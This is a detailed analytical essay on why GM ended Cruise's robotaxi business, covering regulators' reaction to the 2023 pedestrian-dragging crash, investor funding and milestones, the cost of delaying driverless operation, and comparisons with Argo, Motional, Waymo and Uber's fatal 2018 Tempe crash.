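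This explanation accounts well for the three-week gap between the crash and the suspension. Cruise kept its permits while officials thought they were dealing with an accident, and lost them after they concluded that the company had misled them.

Even so, regulators were worried about how Cruise's cars drove before anyone accused the company of hiding this crash. In August 2023, the DMV told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a run of stalled cars and collisions (SFist, 2023). On October 12, an NHTSA official called to warn Cruise that the agency was about to investigate how the company's cars behaved around pedestrians. A Cruise employee wrote afterward that the official had described the company as "quite upfront" about the crash, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. If the employee understood her correctly, at least one regulator was preparing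 to investigate the driving while it still thought Cruise had been open about the crash.

Luu also doubts that a few bad leaders explain the silence. He thinks the conduct that Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more transparent than most of the big ones. His point about safety-critical work suggests that Cruise got into trouble because it behaved like a software company in a business where people expect the habits of aviation or medicine. Replacing executives might not change that. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, as Fortune reported, and sent in its own legal and communications staff, but a year later it closed the robotaxi business. Lack of candor can explain how Cruise lost most of 2024, but not why GM stopped funding it when that delay was nearly over.

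The best test would be the case of a company that reported a similar crash promptly and in full. If that company lost its permits anyway, candor would seem to matter much less than Quinn Emanuel supposed. Internal DMV records showing that officials meant to suspend Cruise's permits for its driving alone would also suggest this.

### Driverless before the evidence was there

Koopman starts his explanation well before October 2023, arguing that Cruise probably took safety drivers out of its cars too early. A person in the car could have stopped the dragging, and could have prevented or shortened many of the incidents in which Cruise cars got stuck in traffic. He thinks the cars' repeated interference with emergency crews gave Cruise ample warning. In his view, business and publicity seem to have influenced the decision to remove the drivers more than safety did.

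San Francisco officials had been making a similar complaint. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said in August 2023 that it wasn't firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles", Hetzner (2023) reported. When a driverless car stops in front of a fire engine, a firefighter has to do the safety driver's job. City Attorney David Chiu filed a motion asking the CPUC to reverse its August approval of round-the-clock paid service. Other cities had less recourse. After someone posted a video of a driverless Cruise car using a bike lane in Austin, the company replied that the car would have stayed out if a cyclist had been there. Austin officials said state law left them no power to regulate such cars, according to Fortune (2023).

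Missy Cummings, who runs George Mason University's robotics center, told NPR that Cruise had been "the bull in a china shop". When she and others discussed which company would have the worst accident, she said, "everyone knew it was going to be Cruise" (reposted by George Mason University, 2024). She said this three months after the crash, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction published beforehand would have been.

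The argument is that a company needs good reason to think it has found most of the dangerous surprises before it removes the safety driver from a system that is still learning. With a driver in the car, a situation the engineers never imagined usually ends in a takeover and a log entry, but without one it can end in a blocked street or an injury. On the day Cruise released its two reports, Koopman warned in *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* (2024) that the company would have to resolve its larger safety problems "to remain viable". GM pulled out less than a year later, though it gave other reasons.

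Koopman's view accounts for the months of smaller failures before the dragging, which the candor explanation passes over. It has more difficulty explaining why Waymo, which also ran cars without safety drivers in San Francisco, was still growing when GM quit. Removing the drivers can't be the whole cause, so Cruise's cars must also have been less ready than Waymo's. Most of the unplanned stops that the city reported in 2022 involved Cruise cars, which supports this but doesn't settle it, because a larger fleet will have more stops even if each car is just as good. Mission Local reported Vogt as saying that Cruise had "the most miles and the most vehicles".

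Koopman also doesn't say in his analysis of the crash how much evidence would have been enough, and two state agencies had approved what Cruise was doing. His claim about motive is an inference. According to GM's annual report for 2022, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, Cruise would deliver its service "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric". Cruise's internal records from 2021 and 2022 could show whether speed or safety took priority when the two conflicted. Koopman's suspicion about business motives would be right if managers fixed the launch date first and then relaxed the safety criteria, but wrong if engineers wrote down the criteria in advance and the cars met them before the drivers left.

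### One crash against the whole record

Twelve days before the crash, Vogt said in a public interview covered by Mission Local, "We cannot expect perfection; there still will be collisions." He followed the same reasoning the day after the crash, when he declined to ground the fleet. In July 2026 Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, made a similar argument about Waymo. He said officials should judge these cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and should not overreact to a viral video or an isolated incident. Smart Cities Dive reported his comments alongside a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers.

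Adkins noted that human drivers in the United States kill more than 36,000 people a year. Few of those deaths attract national attention, but an injury caused by a robotaxi does. If regulators respond to whichever crash is most shocking, they may remove a fleet that hurts fewer people than the drivers who replace it.

Cruise counted one injured pedestrian in about five million miles. If such injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, that count is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between one in 200 million miles and one in 900,000. One injury is therefore too little evidence to conclude that the fleet was either dangerous or safe for pedestrians.

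Some of Cruise's critics accept part of this. Koopman writes that a major crash should not by itself be a reason to stop developing the technology. Smith worried that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" had become shorthand for an event that also involved a hit-and-run driver and happened on roads where Americans tolerate tens of thousands of deaths.

The argument is weaker once a company has found the cause. The dragging came from the software's response to collisions, which Cruise later corrected in a recall. After October 3, Cruise knew that another of its cars might do the same thing in the same position. Vogt could still answer that the position was so unusual that the fleet would do more good than harm in the weeks it took to write a fix. That is reasonable if the fleet was safer than human drivers, which is disputed. Koopman thinks a pause would have served Cruise better in any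 case, by giving it more credibility with regulators.

Defending Cruise on its whole record also requires that record to be complete. Cruise's crash reports to NHTSA had gaps, and not only about this crash, so the defense depends on how candid the company was. Cruise's defenders can't rely on Waymo's results either. The IIHS cautioned that its findings might not apply to other companies, which publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

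This explanation of why Cruise ended is incomplete because it is mostly a claim that Cruise shouldn't have ended, or at least not over one crash. It fits the frustration of Vogt and others who thought regulators had lost their sense of proportion. It doesn't explain GM's decision, which GM said it made for financial reasons. It would fail as a defense of Cruise if a full comparison showed that Cruise's cars crashed as often as human drivers on the same streets, or caused worse injuries, though the general principle would still hold.

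### Which explanations can be true together

GM and Koopman could both be right. A robotaxi with a safety driver has the labor cost of an ordinary taxi plus the cost of its expensive equipment, so the business can make money only once the driver is removed. If Koopman is right about how much evidence a company needs before that point, Cruise faced years more of paying drivers and engineers with almost no income. The commercial problem would then have been the cost of making the cars safe enough. Koopman gave a similar explanation in *The end of Cruise is the beginning of a risky new phase*, where he called GM's decision a recognition that driverless rides on a national scale would take "a decade or more". He also told Reuters that a developer could lose "the whole company" over a bad crash, even as investors press for quick progress.

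The lack of candor explanation is also consistent with GM's account. The suspension took Cruise off the road while its bills continued and Waymo grew, which made catching up more expensive. On this reading, Cruise's silence led indirectly to its end by causing a delay that GM had to fund until it decided to stop. The combined explanation seems more plausible than either alone, because it accounts for both the long delay and the decision to quit just before the Houston launch.

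The sharpest conflict is between Koopman and those who would judge a fleet by its whole record. The hazard planning Koopman calls for has to be done before the safety driver leaves, while the record Vogt appealed to builds up mostly afterward. Anyone who accepts the candor explanation alone must also disagree with Koopman, because they must think an honest Cruise could have fixed its software and carried on. Koopman would expect another serious failure from a company that had not changed how it managed safety.

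### Five questions that divide them

- **Did money set the pace?** Koopman suspects that commercial pressure took the safety drivers out of the cars. In July 2023 Vogt told GM's investors that a city could absorb "several thousand" robotaxis, when Cruise had about 300 in San Francisco, according to Mission Local. GM's account makes money the reason for stopping, but leaves open whether it was also the reason for hurrying.
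- **Does the kind of owner matter?** If Barra is right that running fleets doesn't suit a carmaker, another owner might have kept Cruise alive. The candor explanation puts more weight on Cruise's own leaders, whom GM had largely left alone.
- **How good was Cruise's record?** Vogt rested his defense on it, and San Francisco disputed it.
- **Is a good record enough?** Adkins wants officials to judge driverless cars by their results over millions of miles. Koopman thinks a company also has to show how it has dealt with rare and severe events that those miles may not include.
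- **Who should check?** Cruise decided for itself that its cars were ready, and state officials relied heavily on what it told them. Those who blame its lack of candor can hope that more honest managers would make such a system work, but Koopman's criticism implies that even an honest company may misjudge its own readiness.

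## What GM and other investors paid for, and whether it set the pace

Between 2016 and 2021, investors' valuation of Cruise rose from about $1 billion to $30 billion. In those years Cruise never carried a member of the public without a safety driver. Investors were paying for a business that could exist only without safety drivers, which gave Cruise's managers a reason to remove them quickly. It is harder to establish whether that is why they removed them when they did.

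### What Cruise had shown when the money came

| Date | Financing event | What Cruise had shown on public roads |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | GM completes its purchase of Cruise, paying $581 million at closing | Tests with safety drivers, under a 2015 permit |
| May 2018 | SoftBank commits $2.25 billion and GM adds $1.1 billion; valuation $11.5 billion | Tests with safety drivers; rides for employees |
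| October 2018 | Honda invests $750 million and promises about $2 billion over 12 years; valuation $14.6 billion | The same |
| May 2019 | Existing and new investors add $1.15 billion; valuation $19 billion | The same |
| January to April 2021 | Microsoft, Honda, Walmart and others invest $2.75 billion; valuation $30 billion | First tests with nobody behind the wheel, from December 2020 |
| March 2022 | GM buys SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and takes over its unpaid $1.35 billion | Free driverless rides for the public since February; no driverless fares until June |
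| June 2024 | GM adds $850 million | No driverless service since October 2023; cars back on the road with people driving or supervising |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding robotaxis | Supervised tests, with a driverless restart in Houston due that month |
| February 2025 | GM takes full ownership; Cruise cuts about half its staff | No robotaxi service |

SoftBank invested in Cruise through its Vision Fund, a very large fund for technology companies. According to General Motors' *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018), SoftBank was to get 19.6% of Cruise for $2.25 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $11.5 billion. But SoftBank paid only $900 million at closing, so that valuation depended partly on money that Cruise might never receive.

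SoftBank, Honda, Microsoft and Walmart also committed money early, before Cruise had carried members of the public without a safety driver. Within two months of the first such rides, GM was buying out Cruise's largest outside investor. From then on, GM bore most of the cost of finding out whether the earlier valuations had been right.

When GM bought Cruise in 2016, it thought it was getting a head start. Pamela Fletcher, then a GM executive, told a conference that year that Cruise had attracted the company partly because it was testing "in the wilds of San Francisco", according to Mathews (2024) in *Fortune*. GM put another $592 million into Cruise in 2017.

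### Two purchase prices

Published accounts give two prices for the 2016 purchase. General Motors put the price at $581 million in its annual report for that year, with $291 million in cash and about $290 million in new GM stock. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* gives the price as "at least $1 billion", as many other reports do.

Both figures can be right because they count different things. The lower one, $581 million, is what GM paid for Cruise's shares at closing. Primack (2016) explains in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation* that the higher one, $1 billion, also includes cash held in escrow, retention pay for employees, and further payments if Cruise met its goals. GM treated everything above $581 million as employment costs. Primack's sources, one of whom checked the deal documents, stood by $1 billion, but a GM spokesman would not give exact amounts for the extra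 payments.

The accounting also shows how much of the price was for Cruise's future. GM assigned $490 million to goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot attribute to any particular asset, and wrote that this reflected the benefits it expected from combining the two businesses. It assigned another $130 million to intangible assets, mainly unfinished research. A $39 million deduction, mostly for deferred taxes, brings the total to $581 million. Some of the later awards depended on "specific technology and commercialization milestones", which the filing does not list, so from the start some people at Cruise stood to earn more if it reached the market.

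### Four figures for the 2023 loss

Michigan Public (2024) reported that GM had lost $2.7 billion before taxes on Cruise in 2023. General Motors (2024) gave a pre-tax loss for Cruise of $3.4 billion in the results it released that day. The results and the later annual reports contain four measures that a reader could reasonably call Cruise's loss or spending.

| Measure for 2023 | Amount | What it counts |
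|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $3.479 billion | $102 million of revenue minus all operating costs, including restructuring |
| Loss before taxes | $3.405 billion | The operating loss, plus $107 million of interest and other income, minus $33 million of interest paid |
| Adjusted loss before interest and taxes | $2.695 billion | Leaves out $478 million of restructuring charges and the minority shareholders' part of the loss |
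| Cash used in operations | $1.921 billion | The money that Cruise's operations consumed during the year |

The $2.7 billion loss reported in the news is the adjusted figure, which is $710 million smaller than the pre-tax loss. Restructuring charges account for $478 million of the difference, and the other $232 million seems to be mainly losses that GM assigned to Cruise's other shareholders. The adjusted figure is best for comparing years because it leaves out one-time charges. The cash figure is closest to what another year of Cruise would have cost.

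Cruise had adjusted losses of $1.2 billion in 2021, $1.9 billion in 2022 and $2.7 billion in 2023, according to General Motors' 2023 annual report. Its revenue was a little over $100 million each year. That figure overstates revenue from the taxi business, because GM reclassified most of it in its own accounts as interest and other non-operating income. On the same adjusted basis, GM as a whole earned $12.4 billion in 2023 and would have earned about $15 billion without Cruise.

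### What GM told investors to expect

In 2018, GM predicted that its money and SoftBank's would let Cruise "reach commercialization at scale beginning in 2019". Cruise missed that target, and Demaitre (2022), in *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*, attributed the delay to safety and regulatory concerns. Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022.

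The next target was $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025, but by then Cruise no longer had a robotaxi business. If each robotaxi took in $100,000 a year, Cruise would have needed 10,000 of them to reach $1 billion. The recall after the October 2023 crash covered 950. One former employee told Mathews that Cruise also had an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023.

The target for Cruise's revenue in 2030 was $50 billion a year (Hetzner, 2022, *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*). To reach that from $1 billion in 2025, Cruise would have had to more than double its revenue every year. It would also have needed many more vehicles than its modified Bolts, and GM expected to meet that need with the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel. Cruise postponed work on the Origin indefinitely in June 2024 and recorded $0.6 billion in charges, mostly to write off its Origin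 assets.

These were forecasts, and missing them did not by itself cost Cruise a payment. SoftBank's second installment was different.

### A milestone that anyone can see

An investor who is unsure about a company may pay part of the money now and the rest when the company reaches an agreed milestone, so the investor loses less if the company fails early. The milestone has to be something an outsider can check, such as whether anyone is sitting in the driver's seat. Whether an automated driving system is safe enough is harder to check, because it is a matter of judgment and the people who know the most about it work for the company that wants the money.

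SoftBank held back $1.35 billion, or 60% of its commitment. GM said in its announcement that SoftBank would pay this money when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment". On February 1, 2022, Vogt announced that Cruise had met the condition, but he wrote that SoftBank had agreed to pay "when we started operating fully driverless cars".

A company can try to show that its cars are ready while safety drivers are still in them, for example by counting how often the drivers have to prevent a crash. But it has to take the drivers out to start driverless operation, and if Vogt described the terms accurately, that step released the money.

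A staged investment can affect the decision to launch even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose half of a company's engineers think the cars are ready in February and the other half want to wait until August. The case for February would normally rest on what the company could learn and earn in those six months. With a staged investment, it also includes receiving $1.35 billion six months sooner, and the engineers who want to wait have nothing comparable to offer.

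How much this weighed on Cruise depends on how badly it needed the cash. Cruise wasn't about to run out of money when it opened its driverless service. It had raised $2.75 billion the year before, and Vogt wrote in March 2022 that "our cash position is strong". Cruise ended that year with about $2.9 billion in cash and marketable securities. Without the extra $1.35 billion, it would have had about $1.6 billion, less than the $1.8 billion its operations had used that year, and would probably have had to raise more within a year or so.

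SoftBank never paid the second installment, but the milestone still brought Cruise money, from GM instead. About six weeks after Vogt's announcement, GM bought the fund's shares and promised to invest the $1.35 billion itself. The deal cost GM $3.45 billion in total and raised its ownership to about 80%.

Other terms gave Cruise less reason to hurry. Honda spread about $2 billion of its $2.75 billion commitment over 12 years. Fortune (2018) reported that SoftBank and GM had agreed to wait seven years before either could try to cash out with anyone else. Because they were locked in until 2025, they could tolerate Cruise missing its 2019 target.

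### What six months of waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows when it pays a company to keep its safety drivers for longer. Suppose it spends *S* dollars a year and waits *t* years, and that a serious crash would cost it *L* dollars. Waiting pays if it lowers the probability of such a crash by more than

Δp = (S × t) / L

Paul Jacobson, GM's chief financial officer, put Cruise's spending at about $2 billion a year in December 2024 (Panday, 2024, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*). At that rate, a six-month delay costs $1 billion. If a serious crash would put $10 billion at risk, the delay has to cut the chance of one by more than 10 percentage points to be worth it. A cut from 20% to 8% would be enough, but a cut from 12% to 4% would not, even though it removes two-thirds of the risk. On these numbers, a company that already put its risk below 10%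 would never wait six months.

The answer depends on who is deciding, because the people who pay for a delay are often not the people who lose the most in a crash. The shares and awards in this table are invented.

| Who decides | Cost of six months' delay | Loss from a serious crash | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company as a whole | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10 points |
| A founder with 5%, if the parent company pays all the bills | Nothing | $500 million | Any cut at all |
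| The same founder, who would lose a $100 million award by launching late | $100 million | $500 million | 20 points |
| An outside investor with 10%, who needs to earn 20% a year | $100 million | $1 billion | 10 points |
| The same investor, with an even chance of selling before the crash | $100 million | $500 million | 20 points |
| A parent with 80% that pays all the bills | $1 billion | $8 billion | 12.5 points |
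| The same parent, if the crash also costs its car business $5 billion | $1 billion | $13 billion | 7.7 points |

A founder may be in no more of a hurry than the parent company. A founder who owns shares and spends the parent's money should welcome almost any delay that makes the cars safer, unless there is a personal reward for launching on time. That reward need not be money; being first to run a driverless taxi service might be enough.

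An outside investor may be able to sell its stake, as SoftBank did about a year and a half before the crash. GM couldn't easily do that, and it had more to lose than its investment in Cruise. After the crash, GM's share price fell below $30 for the first time in three years, though a strike was also hurting the company at the time. A carmaker that worries about its reputation has a reason to be more patient than the self-driving company it owns.

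The result also depends heavily on the $10 billion, which is roughly what GM had spent on Cruise. But the loss from a crash is what the business would have been worth without it. At the 2021 valuation of $30 billion, waiting six months would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just 3.3 percentage points. Expecting Cruise to be worth more was therefore a reason to be more careful, unless that value depended on beating Waymo. If a rival got ahead during the six months and Cruise lost a tenth of the $30 billion as a result, the total cost of the delay would be $4 billion and the threshold would rise to 13.3 points.

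The calculation counts the harm to a person injured in a crash only through what the company has to pay. Cruise's reported settlement with the injured woman was about $10 million, a thousandth of $10 billion. Almost all of the loss in the calculation comes from how regulators, riders and investors respond. A company that expected little response would see hardly any financial reason to wait.

### Did the money hurry Cruise?

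Investors might have influenced Cruise's decisions to remove the safety drivers in late 2021 and early 2022, and to enlarge the driverless fleet in 2023.

The timing of Cruise's driverless launch looks suspicious. Dan Ammann, a former GM president who had run Cruise since 2019, left in December 2021 after a dispute with Barra over when Cruise should go public. Vogt took over, and within two months Cruise had opened its driverless cars to the public and announced that it had met SoftBank's condition. Some employees objected. "These vehicles were not ready," one told Mathews. Another thought Cruise had been getting close but had gone "a little bit too early". Mathews also heard about cars freezing in the middle of four-way stops and failing to detect objects close to the ground.

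But the longer history suggests that the money did not control the schedule. SoftBank offered the $1.35 billion in May 2018, and Cruise took almost four years to claim it. Cruise could have tried to go driverless in 2019, when GM had told investors to expect a launch, but it postponed the launch. A third former employee described the cars as "thoroughly tested" by 2022, after billions of simulated miles, work on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. This person also recalled that small problems that year led Cruise to shrink the fleet or stop it entirely.

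Regulators had also given permission. By February 2022, Cruise had held its permit to test without drivers for more than a year and its DMV deployment permit for four months. These permits show that Cruise didn't act before the law allowed it to, and that it didn't choose the date alone. They are much weaker evidence that the cars were ready, because the DMV relied on the company's own certification.

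The evidence of haste is stronger for 2023. Cruise had 70 robotaxis in San Francisco at the end of 2022, and by August it was running about 300 there at night. People who worked there told Mathews that Vogt had become intensely focused on growth, and one claimed he was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment. Two people sensed that GM was monitoring them, and one summed up the feeling as "GM expects us to produce" and "Waymo is better than us". Barra was still promoting Cruise's expansion plans to analysts on the day California suspended its permits. A larger fleet encounters rare situations more often, so growing quickly could matter as much as removing the drivers.

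These accounts come from a few former employees, most of them unnamed, who spoke after the crash and after many of their colleagues had lost their jobs. The accounts also don't distinguish pressure from investors from a belief that the cars would save lives. According to one of them, Vogt talked about drunk-driving deaths at almost every company meeting, so he may have had a reason to hurry even without investors waiting.

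Even without a stock market listing, Cruise's employees could gain from a rise in its valuation, which depended on driverless cars. When GM ruled out a public offering in 2022, Cruise gave them a new form of equity that they could sell at intervals.

GM's behavior after the crash is some evidence that it would accept a slower pace. It put $1.3 billion into Cruise in 2024, when Cruise ran no driverless service. It cut the budget and let Cruise plan to map each city again, then offer supervised rides, and only then remove the drivers. Steve Kenner, the new chief safety officer, could veto any step, even putting manually driven cars on the street. But the crash had already cost GM a lot by then, so its behavior doesn't show what it wanted in 2022, when Cruise was its best answer to Tesla and Waymo. GM already owned most of Cruise in 2022, so it could probably have slowed the company down.

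Investors' expectations probably contributed to the rapid growth of 2023, but the evidence that they set the date for removing the drivers is weaker. No public document shows that GM or any other investor told Cruise to remove its drivers by a certain day. Nor does any show that Cruise's safety staff chose the day, or that the cars had met written criteria that nobody relaxed to fit the schedule. The exact test in SoftBank's agreement and the milestones that earned Cruise's staff extra pay aren't public.

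### Why GM stopped paying

Jacobson told investors on December 10, 2024, that GM had spent the past year reviewing its self-driving strategy and had talked to potential investors in Cruise. He said none of the options seemed to serve GM's shareholders, mainly because a robotaxi business would need much more time and money beyond the $10 billion already invested. He did not name the potential investors or describe what they had offered. Ending the robotaxi work would save more than $1 billion a year, over half of what Cruise was spending.

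GM could have afforded to continue. Its 2024 annual report shows that its car business brought in $23.9 billion in cash from operations that year, and the $1.3 billion it put into Cruise was about 5% of that. GM spent $7.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks in the same year. On December 1, 2023, two months after the crash, it had advanced $10 billion in a single payment to buy back stock, about as much as it had put into Cruise in eight years.

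Cruise couldn't offer a return that competed with those uses. GM said it aimed to earn an average of at least 20% a year on the capital it invested. Cruise lost $1.7 billion in 2024 on the adjusted measure and had no date for a profit, so it would have needed enormous earnings later to meet that standard. Barra's phrase "capital allocation priorities" means roughly that GM could afford to fund Cruise but no longer expected a large enough return soon enough.

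GM owned about 90% of Cruise at the time and had agreements to raise its stake above 97%. The remaining shares had already lost much of their value. Early in 2024, GM had offered employees about $11 or $12 a share, according to one of them. The price had been about $25 a few months earlier. GM recorded another $0.5 billion in charges for the shutdown, mainly for expected job cuts, office leases and write-downs of intangible assets.

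In February 2025 GM took full ownership of Cruise, and Cruise cut about half its remaining staff. Many of the engineers who stayed went to work on automation for cars GM sells to the public.

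## What happened to other self-driving companies and their owners

Ford and Volkswagen closed the self-driving company they funded together about two years before GM gave up on robotaxis. After GM left, Mathews counted Tesla as the only American carmaker still competing. Perhaps carmakers are poor owners for this kind of business, and the crash on Fifth Street mattered less than it seems. Other self-driving companies have had several kinds of owner, so their histories offer a rough test of this explanation.

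| Company | Owner | Deal | Driverless at the time? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | GM, a carmaker | Purchase, 2016; $581 million at closing | No | GM ended its robotaxi work in December 2024 |
| nuTonomy | Delphi, a parts supplier soon renamed Aptiv | Purchase, 2017; $400 million, plus up to $50 million later | No | Part of Motional |
| Motional | Hyundai, a carmaker, and Aptiv | Joint venture, 2020; half each, valued at $4 billion | No | Hyundai holds a majority; paid driverless rides began on December 2, 2026 |
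| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen, both carmakers | Majority funding; Ford from 2017 with $1 billion, Volkswagen from 2020 | No | Closed in October 2022 |
| Lyft's Level 5 unit | Lyft, a ride-hailing company, then Toyota, a carmaker | In-house work; Toyota bought it in 2021 for $550 million | No | Part of Toyota's software business |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Uber, a ride-hailing company, then Aurora, a self-driving company | In-house work from 2015; Uber agreed in 2020 to hand it to Aurora for shares | No | Aurora runs driverless trucks in Texas |
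| Zoox | Amazon, a technology company | Purchase, 2020; reportedly about $1.2 billion | No | Robotaxis in San Francisco and Las Vegas |
| Waymo | Alphabet, a technology company | In-house work from 2009; first outside investors in 2020 | Yes, for some riders near Phoenix | The largest American robotaxi service |
| Tesla's system | Tesla, a carmaker | In-house work; no deal | Does not apply | Robotaxis in Austin and Las Vegas |

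Waymo is far ahead of the others. In June 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 metropolitan areas, while Zoox had roughly 50 robotaxis, according to The Next Web's *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (2026). CBT News reported that investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, which is about four times Cruise's peak. Waymo was also the only company in the table that had begun driverless operation before the investment or purchase listed there, while investors in and buyers of the other companies paid for engineers and the expectation of future driverless service.

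Only two of these carmakers bought a self-driving company outright. GM bought Cruise, and Toyota bought Lyft's self-driving unit, Level 5. Ford and Volkswagen each held about 39% of Argo, and Lyft and Argo's founders and employees held the rest. Alphabet and Tesla developed their own systems.

A sole owner that no longer wants to fund a self-driving company has to sell it, absorb it or close it. In a joint venture, one partner can stop paying and the company may survive if the other pays more. That happened at Motional in 2024, when Aptiv stopped funding it and Hyundai invested more and took a majority stake. Motional cut jobs and postponed its driverless launch. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) describes it as a company that "nearly disappeared".

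Hyundai's Motional had run a pilot service in Las Vegas with safety drivers since 2022, and its cars had covered more than a million test miles (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*). It now carries paying Uber customers there without safety drivers. The service opened with only a handful of cars (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). The launch shows that a traditional carmaker can keep funding self-driving cars through a long delay, but it is too recent to show whether Hyundai will make money or how safe the cars are.

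### Argo AI

Ford invested in Argo in 2017 and expected to bring Level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021, according to Just Auto. Volkswagen joined in 2020. Argo began driving without safety drivers in parts of Miami and Austin in May 2022, with its own employees as passengers, and closed five months later.

Ford had concluded that the business was too far off. On its earnings call that October, Ford (2022) told investors that the industry had spent an estimated $100 billion or more on Level 4 driving and had not yet found a profitable business model at scale. It preferred to spend its money developing its own driver assistance and eyes-off driving. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022) that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create driverless technology itself. If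 another company eventually sold the technology to carmakers, Ford could save years of losses by waiting to buy it.

Ford reduced the value of its Argo investment in its accounts by $2.7 billion, which gave it a net loss of $827 million for the quarter, CarScoops reported. The charge reflected money Ford had already put into Argo and was unlikely to recover, so it required no new cash payment.

Volkswagen left because Ford did, according to people who spoke to Fortune. Volkswagen said publicly that it wanted to develop the technology faster and more cheaply, and its chief executive, Oliver Blume, said that "focus and speed count". It kept its commercial vehicle division working on Level 4 driverless transport services and gave its software company, Cariad, the job of automating passenger cars. Cariad worked with Bosch, a large parts supplier, but that partnership has since ended, Euronext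 reported.

Neither of Argo's main owners blamed a crash for its closure. That makes GM's account of Cruise more believable, because two other carmakers had looked at similar costs and left without the pressure of a scandal. The closure is weaker evidence against carmakers as owners, because Ford said Argo had also failed to attract new investors, so other kinds of owners could have kept it going but didn't. They may have had little choice, though, since both main owners were leaving and a newcomer would have had to pay for almost everything.

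### The death in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit had a safety driver in every test car. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of those cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but can't punish anyone, spent 20 months on the case and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

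The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was crossing its path. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers.

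The car hit her at 39 mph, 1.2 seconds after its software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that it wouldn't brake violently for false alarms and the safety driver would have a chance to take over. After that second, the car could no longer stop in time, and the engineers had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking would only soften a crash.

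The delay probably made the impact much worse. If the car was doing about 43 mph when the delay began, it was roughly 72 feet from her. Its speed after braking over a distance *d* follows from

v² = v₀² − 2ad

Uber's system limited braking to 0.71 g, or 22.9 ft/s². Braking at that rate over the whole 72 feet would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph.

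The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because Volvo's and Uber's radar might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

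The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber had assessed its risks poorly, supervised its safety drivers badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It blamed all three failures on an inadequate safety culture, meaning an organization's shared values and habits for handling danger. The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

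Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Shortly before Herzberg's death, an employee had reportedly warned in an email, quoted by The Robot Report, that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

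Uber's case closely resembles Koopman's complaint about Cruise. Both companies removed a person who might have caught the software's mistakes, and could then run more cars. But no carmaker owned Uber's unit, so a ride-hailing company can evidently create pressure to expand a test program as easily as a carmaker can.

Uber stopped testing after the crash. It removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people back in each car and hired safety managers. In a simulation of the crash, its newer software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber chose to restart slowly when it resumed road tests in December 2018, and a year later it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

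### How Uber left

Some investors still backed Uber's self-driving unit after the crash. In 2019, Toyota and the parts maker Denso invested $667 million and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million, at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). SoftBank's fund was already backing Cruise, so it now had money in two rival self-driving programs.

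By late 2020 Uber's self-driving unit was using up about $500 million a year and was due to run out of money by the end of 2021. Uber wanted to turn a profit that year, and some of its investors, including SoftBank, had spent months privately urging it to reconsider, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020). In December it agreed to give the unit to Aurora, a self-driving company with half as many employees as the unit.

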